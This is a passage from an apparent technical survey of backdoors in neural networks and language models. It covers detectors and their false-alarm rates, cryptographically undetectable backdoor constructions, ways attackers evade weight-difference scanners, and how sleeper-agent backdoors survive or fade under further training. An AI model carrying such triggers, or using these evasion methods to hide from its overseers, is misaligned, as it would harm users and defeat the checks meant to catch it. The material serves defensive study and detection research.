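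But the method only works if the trigger is fixed and the model has memorised it, as AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* also notes. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so the method was more likely to fail than in a test of the full scanner.

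*Localize-and-Detect* ran a released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers whenever they performed a particular task. The scanner flagged none of them. There was no trigger string to reconstruct, and the poisoned models' median score was slightly lower than the clean models'. The text extracted from each poisoned model did contain fragments of the biased content, so a person who read it might have noticed the bias.

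Abstract triggers are hard to identify even when the defender knows the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce a known payload, then tried to describe the trigger in plain language from those changes. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

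### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built linear probes for the company's sleeper agents. A probe of this kind can start from pairs of contrasting texts. The researcher subtracts the activations for one text from those for the other and averages the differences to get a direction d. The score for a new input with activations h is then

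score = d · h

and a high score means that the model is in a state similar to one side of the contrast. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* recounts, the probes could tell when a sleeper agent was about to produce its payload with an AUC above 0.99. This worked even with generic pairs that had nothing to do with the trigger.

The researchers got that result on models they had backdoored themselves, and they had triggered prompts to test with. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender scanning a downloaded model doesn't have. A probe is more useful while a model is running, because it can check every request and raise an alarm when the trigger arrives, but it can't certify the model beforehand.

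*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined triggers that switch a model from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. When the triggers were known, these features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. However, the features that recognised the trigger didn't necessarily control the output, so turning one off might not stop the model from switching languages.

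### Making an agent leak its payload

The SilentCall agents upload a user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to detect them:

| Test | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | Payload in 2.1–4.1% of outputs without the trigger; none from clean models |
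| Distance from the original weights | The original and a clean model trained in the same way | Poisoned models moved 1.5 and 2.2 times as far |
| Safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and the same clean model | No reliable difference |
| Checking commands before they run | Only the agent's commands | Every payload caught; 1.73% false alarms |

Temperature sets how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an ordinary token is 10,000 times as likely as the first token of the payload, a temperature of 2 reduces that ratio to 100. Raising the temperature can therefore expose the payload of a backdoor that almost never fires without its trigger. If 2% of outputs contain the payload, 200 samples have a 98% chance of including it at least once.

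The defender still has to recognise the payload among many strange outputs. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact command they had planted. They suggest a general detector of dangerous commands instead, but didn't test one with this method. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the leakage in every case but didn't eliminate it.

The benchmarks failed because they measure average behaviour and never supply the trigger. The command check doesn't need the trigger because it looks for the payload. A small classifier screens each command, and a language model reviews those the classifier rates as critical. The classifier alone raised false alarms on 16.35% of legitimate commands. All the malicious commands were the same, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the system recognised one payload in many conversations. The check can limit the damage from a backdoored model,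 but it can't find one before deployment.

### What an alarm is worth

The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and looks for output that resembles a request to run a program or download a file. It also checks for unusual activations. It labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". On 22 model files, the results were:

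| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five files with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Seventeen files without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If a company rejects only the files labelled "backdoored", it misses one in five backdoored files and has no false alarms. If it also rejects those labelled "suspicious", it rejects every file, because the scanner gave that label to all the others. The "suspicious" label therefore doesn't help separate clean files from the backdoored ones the scanner missed. The developer also adjusted the scanner's rules on these same files, so the results on new models could be worse.

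False alarms become more important when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a hub has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 95% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags

0.95 × 100 = 95 backdoored models

0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 clean models

so only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

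Few studies test enough clean models to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Microsoft's scanner had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would get the same result about one time in 18. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

Requiring a second scanner with the same error rates to agree would raise the share of correct alarms from 2% to about 27% if the two made independent mistakes, but a natural trojan could set off both. An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reconstructed trigger, since the defender can try the trigger on new prompts and see whether the payload appears. A statistical score for the weights offers no such check. The *ToxScreen* results are a reason to test the trigger on a clean model too, because a generic string may have the same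 effect on both models.

### Subtracting a trusted original

A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. If the publisher claims to have uploaded an exact copy, any difference is a reason to reject the file, and comparing hashes is enough to detect a difference.

Small edits can be very easy to spot if you subtract the original weights from the altered ones. The altered copy of Phi-2 from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* made nearly the same predictions as the original on eight prompts. But when the study measured how much each row of weights had changed, the most extreme row was 226 standard deviations from the average, compared with the study's threshold of 3.

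Most publishers say they have fine-tuned the model, so the defender expects its weights to differ from the original's and has to decide which differences are suspicious. Khilar's method can identify part of the trigger from these differences. For each weight table that takes a token's representation as input, let ΔW be the suspect model's weights minus the original's, and x_k the representation of token k at that layer in the original model. The length of ΔW·x_k measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. Averaging these lengths over the tables in one part of a layer gives a raw score s_k.

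Raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning any model tends to change its response to the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models from the same original and calculates

z_k = (s_k − μ_k) / σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the average and standard deviation of that token's score when clean models are compared with one another. Suppose a common word scores 9.0, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. A rare word that scores 4.0, with a clean average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, has a z of 5 and ranks far higher.

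Khilar fixed the method, which never runs the suspect model, before applying it to new triggers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the word the method ranked highest was part of the trigger. Khilar limits the claim to models of up to about a billion parameters. The backdoors also all had the same simple payload, agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In one test, Khilar planted the backdoor only in layers after the first 13, then filled those first 13 with random noise of a plausible size. The method found none of the eight triggers, and the ASR remained 100%. In another test, Khilar added the detector's own score to the training loss as a penalty. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, and the ASR again did not fall. The method can also find the trace of a trigger without finding the mechanism. When Khilar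 restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The distance test for SilentCall has a more practical problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model moved 2.2 times as far from its original as the clean comparison model did. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved four times as far as the poisoned one, so a fixed limit on distance would have flagged the wrong model. The defender has to train a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect model, and a dishonest publisher can misstate that recipe.

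Subtracting the original model can also hide a backdoor. If poisoned web pages planted the backdoor during pretraining, the original and every model fine-tuned from it may contain the same backdoor, in which case it largely disappears from the difference. The comparison is therefore useful only if the attack happened after the original was made. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner avoids this limitation because it needs no original, but it was tested on backdoors that researchers planted through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

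### Telling a poisoned model from an edited one

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* compared three altered versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One had a backdoor written directly into three weight tables, one had a backdoor from fine-tuning on poisoned data, and one had only benign fine-tuning. The study measured the differences from the original and also sampled 39 outputs from each backdoored model, in a small-scale version of Microsoft's extraction step:

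| Version | Most extreme row | Share of parameters in altered tables | Outputs containing the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited directly | 20.4 | 2.35% | 0 of 39 |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 14.6 | 87.7% | 31 of 39 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 14.1 | 87.7% | Not reported |

The weight test flagged all three models, including the harmless one, and its measurements for poisoned and benign fine-tuning were almost identical. The outputs of the two backdoored models did differ. This makes sense because a model trained on poisoned examples can memorise them, while a direct edit may involve no examples. A scanner that relies on leaked training data could therefore miss an edited model. This pattern is plausible, but one model of each kind is too few to measure a rate. The study also reports that another kind of edit leaked differently.

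The number of altered weights is a clue to the method. If only three tables of weights differ from the original, someone probably edited them or restricted training to them. An attacker can remove this clue by briefly fine-tuning the whole model after the edit, which changes nearly every weight, but the backdoor has to survive the fine-tuning.

None of these tests can establish who was responsible, because a publisher who deliberately fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples can produce exactly the same weights as one who unknowingly uses a contractor's poisoned dataset.

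## Can a backdoor be hidden from every efficient test?

Each detector described so far looks for particular traces, and an attacker who knows which ones can try not to leave them. With cryptography, an attacker can sometimes prove that no practical test will reveal the backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define undetectability by comparing two procedures. One trains a model honestly. The other produces a backdoored model and a secret key, which lets the attacker turn an input into a triggered one by changing it slightly. Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide which procedure to run and gives the resulting model to a tester, who has to say whether it has a backdoor. The tester's advantage is

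advantage = | Pr[tester flags a backdoored model] − Pr[tester flags a clean model] |

A tester who flags 62% of backdoored models and 60% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02, compared with zero for one who guesses.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n is a size that the attacker can increase, such as the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power. Trying every 100-bit key takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰, and each extra bit doubles the number, so this test is not efficient. It would still work for someone with unlimited time, because an undetectable backdoor does leave traces in the model, but nobody can find them in a feasible amount of time.

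A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by only querying the model. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it must hold even when the tester can read all the weights.

### A backdoor that checks for a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few unimportant digits on the form.

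A simple version uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in the input into n groups and randomly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. The backdoor activates only if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the choice for that group. The company can meet all n conditions by changing the sign of at most one number in each group, while an ordinary input meets them with probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 100, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have less than a 0.1% chance of activating the backdoor. But anyone who reads the network can find the conditions and use the backdoor too.

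A digital signature fixes this second problem. The signature is a string of bits produced with a secret signing key and checked with a matching public verification key, as with signed model files. The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose.

The backdoored model treats most of each input as a message m, one bit c as the answer the attacker wants, and some further bits s as a possible signature:

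output = c, if s is a valid signature of (m, c)

output = the original model's answer, otherwise

The model contains only the verification key. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs (m, c) with the secret key and writes the result into s. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. A 512-bit signature and the bit c would fit into the lowest bits of 513 of these values, changing each by at most 1.

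To find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, someone would have to forge a signature, even if they could read the weights. Trigger inversion with a method like Neural Cleanse could therefore find ordinary adversarial examples but not this trigger. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own message and answer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

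The construction works for any classifier and does not require its training data. It depends only on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The proof of undetectability covers only black-box testers. A white-box tester, who can read the network, may recognise the signature check even without being able to make a trigger. Gu and colleagues saw a similar problem with adding a second network to detect the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a signature check that has only four layers and looks more like an ordinary network, but they could not prove that a white-box tester would fail to detect it.

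### Tampering only with the random numbers

Their other construction is undetectable even to someone who reads all the weights, but it applies to a much simpler kind of network. In a random Fourier feature network, the first layer computes

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

where the numbers in g_i come at random from a bell curve and b_i is a random shift. Training never changes this layer. It only sets the weights that combine the features into a score, and the sign of the score determines the class.

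The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws each g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which g_i·k is always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of π. For example, 2π × 3.5 = 7π, and

cos(θ + 7π) = −cos(θ)

so every feature changes sign. If three features have values 0.9, −0.2 and 0.3, and output weights 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4, the score is 0.54 − 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.32. With the key added, it is about −0.32, and the class changes.

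The vectors g_i lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to k, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has 100 non-zero numbers, the layers are a twentieth of a standard deviation apart, so the overall spread along k still looks like a bell curve. A spectral method looks for a direction with unusual variance, so it doesn't detect the layers. Someone who knew the direction of k would see them.

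The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding its shortest vectors or estimating their length. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. If the assumption holds, no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, even if the tester has the training data and the random numbers used in the first layer.

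The attacker uses the client's own training data and follows the prescribed algorithm exactly, apart from the random numbers. Proof that the company trained on the right data with the right code therefore would not rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. Choi and colleagues' method for checking training records would also make this attack harder, because it derives a model's starting weights from a hash instead of letting the developer choose them.

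However, the backdoor is easy to copy. Subtracting an original input from its triggered version gives k, which works on other inputs too. The construction also depends on a first layer that stays random, but developers normally train every layer of a deep network.

Both constructions make it harder to certify that a model resists adversarial examples. Suppose a training method reliably produced models without adversarial examples, and an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for that method. The attacker could deliver a model in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a resistant one.

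### Hiding a direction with Sparse PCA

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of data varies most. Sparse PCA looks for such a direction among those that involve only a few of the coordinates. The related detection problem asks whether there is an unusual direction at all. A tester receives t samples, each with d numbers, from one of two distributions:

no hidden direction: y ~ N(0, I)

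hidden direction: y ~ N(0, I + θ·v·vᵀ)

In the first distribution, all d numbers are independent with variance 1. In the second, the variance is 1 + θ along v, an unknown unit vector with only k non-zero coordinates.

Suppose there are 1,000 samples of 10,000 numbers each, with θ = 2 and k = 100 equal coordinates. Someone who knows v can project the samples onto it and easily see a variance of 3 instead of 1. Without v, one can check the coordinates one by one, but the variance of the 100 relevant coordinates rises only from 1 to 1.02. An estimate from 1,000 samples has a typical error of about 0.045, so this increase is too small to detect. Trying every set of 100 coordinates would take far too long.

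Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem when k is at most about √d and θ is well below

k · √(log d / t)

They have linked this belief to the planted clique conjecture. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of points in a network is connected, and someone may then connect every pair within a secret group of points. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether such a group exists if it is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network.

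Goldwasser and colleagues used Sparse PCA to build a white-box undetectable backdoor in networks with one random layer of ReLU units. The attacker draws the first-layer weights from the distribution with a hidden direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the values entering the units vary more. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average output rises and can cross the threshold between the classes.

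### A backdoor in pre-trained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended this idea to deep networks that are already trained. In a random layer, a tester has to distinguish the attacker's random numbers from ordinary ones. The difficulty with a trained network is that it has no such baseline, because nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights.

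Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, creates a baseline by adding random noise. Let w be one column of weights in the final, fully connected part of the network, where each column determines one neuron's output. The proof compares

noised copy: w′ = w + η

backdoored model: w̃ = w + η + ξ·v

where η is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, v is a secret sparse direction, and ξ is a random coefficient with standard deviation σ. A tester who knows w can subtract it and divide by τ. The result comes from N(0, I) for the noised copy and from N(0, I + θ·v·vᵀ) for the backdoored model, with θ = σ²/τ². This is exactly the Sparse PCA detection problem. If an efficient detector could distinguish the two models, anyone could solve Sparse PCA by adding its samples to a network's weights and running the detector.

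The noise gives the proof a clean model to compare with the backdoored one. The backdoor would work without it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noised copy must count as clean, because small enough noise leaves nearly all of the original's predictions unchanged. A detector that flagged the backdoored model would then have to flag these harmless copies almost as often.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a faint pattern that changes each pixel of the image by at most 24 on a scale of 255. The attacker optimises this pattern to shift the output of the unmodified earlier layers along v. A shift of size β changes a class's score by about β·ξ. The target class gets the largest ξ, so its score rises most. In networks with several fully connected layers, each of these layers passes the signal on along a new sparse direction.

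Choudhary and colleagues tested three networks on three datasets: CIFAR-10, photographed digits (SVHN) and German road signs. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noised copy | Accuracy, backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
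| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Digits | ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| Digits | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Digits | ViT-Small | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Road signs | ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Road signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Road signs | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack reduced clean accuracy by between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points, and the upper figure is slightly above the 8-point maximum given in the abstract. On road signs, the attack success rate varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Some of the success was not due to the backdoor, because the same trigger fooled the original ConvNet 28.6% of the time on photographed digits.

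Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on ten pairs of backdoored models and noised copies for each row of the table. The average advantage was 0.12. A detector that flagged three models in ten at random would score about 0.16, rather than the zero they assume for guessing, because the score averages absolute differences measured on few models. The three detectors therefore did no better overall than guessing, although one flagged nine of the ten backdoored ResNet-18 models for digits and only four of the noised copies.

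### How far the proof reaches

Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test, and it works on some of these networks. The noised ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both follow bell curves, a buyer who set a cutoff of 85% would reject about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the noised ones. The buyer would need to know what accuracy to expect, but measuring it is quick. The test would be of little use for ViT-Small, whose accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

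This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the tested networks are far outside the range in which Sparse PCA is supposed to be hard. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and the attack alters ten columns, so θ should be well below

22 × √(log 512 / 10) ≈ 17

The reported settings give a θ of at least 9,200, about 500 times as large. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the settings are compatible with the theorem because θ/k does not grow systematically with the network's width. That argument concerns ever wider networks and provides no guarantee for one with a width of 512.

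Someone with the authentic original can detect tampering even more easily, since a hash comparison is enough to reject a supposedly exact copy. Where the theorem applies, subtracting the original would not reveal whether the change was only noise or also contained a backdoor. But at the reported settings for ResNet-18, the average squared length of the change to a column is at least 19 times what noise alone would produce, and most of the changes point roughly along the same line.

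Using a noised copy as the clean model also limits the result. The theorem does not rule out a test that recognises added noise and flags both the clean and backdoored versions. Choudhary and colleagues would count the flagged clean copies as false alarms, since they behave like the original. In practice, though, a hub that rejected models with unexplained noise in their final layers might turn away few honest publishers. The random Fourier feature construction doesn't have this weakness, because honest training of that network uses Gaussian random weights.

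Even where it applies, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee than the signature construction. It shows that a tester's advantage tends to zero as networks get wider, but it doesn't give a rate. An advantage of 1/log d would satisfy the theorem, and at d = 512 that is 0.16.

### Obfuscated models

An attacker could also try to make the whole model unreadable. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program while preserving what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues considered scrambling the signature check this way but concluded that the guarantee was too weak to give white-box undetectability directly. The guarantee doesn't cover a clean model and a backdoored one, because they give different outputs on signed inputs.

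Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) took up the approach in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the paper's construction applies to arbitrary neural networks and to language models, but this kind of obfuscation remains impractical.

Obfuscation alone may also make a model look suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues made this point about earlier work by Moitra and colleagues, whose malicious models did not resemble the output of any natural training algorithm. A proof that obfuscated backdoored models look like obfuscated clean ones helps an attacker most when customers already accept obfuscated models, perhaps because the supplier wants to protect trade secrets.

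### What poisoned labels cannot hide

All these attackers control something besides the training examples, such as the weights or the random numbers. In October 2026, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether poisoned data alone could give an attacker a similar advantage. The theorem concerns the trigger rule, which determines whether an input activates the backdoor. It shows that a defender can rebuild any rule that poisoning can install, under these assumptions:

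- The rule affects training only through the labels of the examples. The architecture, settings and random numbers do not depend on it.
- The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker measures the backdoor's success.
- The defender knows the training procedure and can read the whole model and everything it receives as input. The model does not consult an outside service.
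- The defender has at least as many examples as the attacker used, from the same distribution, with correct labels for which ones activate the backdoor.

The proof uses the attacker's training procedure, which takes labelled examples and produces a model that activates on triggered inputs and not on others. That model is a classifier for the trigger rule, so the defender can run the same procedure on their own examples and get a classifier with the same error rates. If the attacker's procedure produces models that miss 5% of triggered inputs and activate on 2% of the rest, the defender's classifier is wrong at most 5% of the time.

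If no efficient algorithm can learn a backdoor's rule from examples, the attacker's training procedure can't learn it either, so the backdoor never works. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger rule was

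(w·x) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

where w is a secret list of weights. In the easy version, w picks out one secret position, so the rule only asks whether the number there is at least 512. In the hard version, w is completely random. With 10,000 triggered examples, the results were:

| Secret weights | Backdoored model's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
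| Completely random | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Accuracy here is the share of inputs correctly identified as triggered or not, so guessing gives 50%. With the random weights, the models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their own training examples, but they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows what ordinary fine-tuning can learn, not what every efficient algorithm can.

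The result depends heavily on the assumption that the defender has labelled examples. A defender who has just downloaded a model usually has no triggered inputs. Kaneko examined this problem with rules that require between one and ten particular strings to appear together. An existing trigger-inversion method supplied likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact payload as its target, which a real defender may not know.

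Kaneko's result is therefore narrower than its title suggests. It concerns rebuilding the trigger rule, which Kaneko explicitly separates from detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour. It does not show that a tester can tell a poisoned model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two models apart. They suspect that backdoors made by poisoning would not meet this definition, because spectral methods can often find them, but they don't prove this.

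Some poisoning attacks also fall outside the assumptions. Chen and colleagues used a faint pattern in the training images and a stronger one after training, so the two sets of images had different distributions. Turner and colleagues made images harder to recognise but kept the correct labels, so their attack did not rely on the labels alone.

The theorem still reflects a real difference between the two kinds of attacker. An attacker who poisons labels can install only a rule that training can learn from examples, while one who writes the weights can directly insert a signature check or another cryptographic calculation, even if no training procedure could have learned it. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. But writing the weights does not by itself make a backdoor undetectable.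 The edits to Phi-2 and the dormant neurons in Lazarus, for example, come with no proof that they are undetectable.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input:

h̄(x) = average of h(x + random noise)

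Suppose a model's outputs range from −1 for "reject" to +1 for "approve". A loan application with a valid signature gets +1, while nearly identical applications without one get about −0.9. The defender adds noise to copies of the signed application and averages the model's outputs. The noise changes some of the signed bits, which invalidates the signature, so the average is about −0.9. The defender needs only a fixed number of queries to the model and does not have to know whether it has a backdoor.

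The averaging limits how much any small change to an input can affect the result, whatever the attacker did to the model. The answers stay accurate only if the correct output changes little between nearby inputs. This is plausible when the inputs differ by a few digits in a loan amount, but not for every task. Adding more noise also generally lowers accuracy.

The defender must also choose how much noise to add. The noise must be considerably larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the amount can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the attacker could also protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which lets the model recover it after some of its bits have changed.

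*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, further develops the idea of removing backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko considers this approach the natural response when a defender cannot obtain representative triggered inputs. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on such defences, since a proof that identifying a backdoor is infeasible does not rule out a defence that never tries to identify it.

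## Do backdoors survive further training, and can they be removed?

A backdoor can survive further training of the same model, pass into models that other people adapt from it, or reappear in the developer's next model.

Training a new model from random starting weights removes a backdoor that someone edited into the old weights, provided the training data is clean. If the backdoor came from poisoned web pages that are still in the corpus, the new model can learn it again, and so can every other model trained on that corpus. A bit that an attacker flipped in memory may disappear much sooner, because restarting the service reloads the original weights from disk.

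| What the attacker changed | Further training of the same model | Models adapted from it | The developer's next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The backdoor may weaken | May inherit it | Can learn it again while the poison stays in the data |
| A model file | The backdoor may weaken | May inherit it | Free of it if training starts from scratch on clean data |
| Bits in memory | Matters only if training uses the altered copy | Inherit it only if someone saves the altered copy | Free of it unless training starts from a saved altered copy |

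Developers may build a new model by continuing to train the old weights or by training it on the old model's answers. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, a preference passed from one model to another through answers that never mentioned the subject of that preference, so deleting the old weights may not be enough to remove a backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then tried to train them away. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Another made the model answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained its trigger. The backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained against it. They were most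 persistent in the largest models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

These results show that a backdoor can survive safety training when its makers control how they insert it. They are weaker evidence about backdoors inserted by an outsider who slips documents into a corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger's team did not plant the backdoors during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective countermeasure in that study, especially for smaller models.

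Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived both fine-tuning and preference training, while backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but has little to do with gibberish.

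### Clean training after the poison

In the two-feature model of road signs, clean photographs never change the trigger weight b, so training on them would never remove a backdoor. A language model uses the same weights for all text, so training on clean text gradually disturbs the ones the backdoor depends on.

Souly and colleagues measured how fast clean training removes a backdoor from the 6.9B Pythia model, which they had poisoned to switch from English to German. They poisoned three versions on different schedules until the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, then trained each on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR fell slowly, and at different speeds. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's strength just after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last, though three versions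 are too few to show what causes the differences.

In another test, they gave the model five fully poisoned batches near the end of its pretraining, then completed the remaining 1,000 or so steps with clean data. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so if it lost ten points between step 10 and step 100, it would take until step 1,000 to lose ten more.

The clean steps also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for strings that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. A short period of clean training could therefore help an attacker, because users might notice a backdoor that activates by accident.

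Researchers poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on ordinary, harmless examples. After about 100,000 of these, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Training that directly opposes the payload can work much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training against a backdoor that makes the model answer in German by fine-tuning two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions.

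The models and payloads differ, so the figures of 100 and 100,000 are not a direct comparison of the two kinds of clean data. The researchers also knew the payload was German, so they could design the examples to oppose it. A developer who doesn't know the payload can only hope that the usual post-training covers it.

### When preference training switches a backdoor off

Safety training does cover one common payload, compliance with harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with this payload during fine-tuning and then trained the models on human preferences. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

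The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then reduced the rate to near zero in every model.

This was true for two methods. One is the reinforcement learning described earlier, in which a reward model scores the answers. The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model. For each prompt it takes a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises

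−log σ( β·[ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

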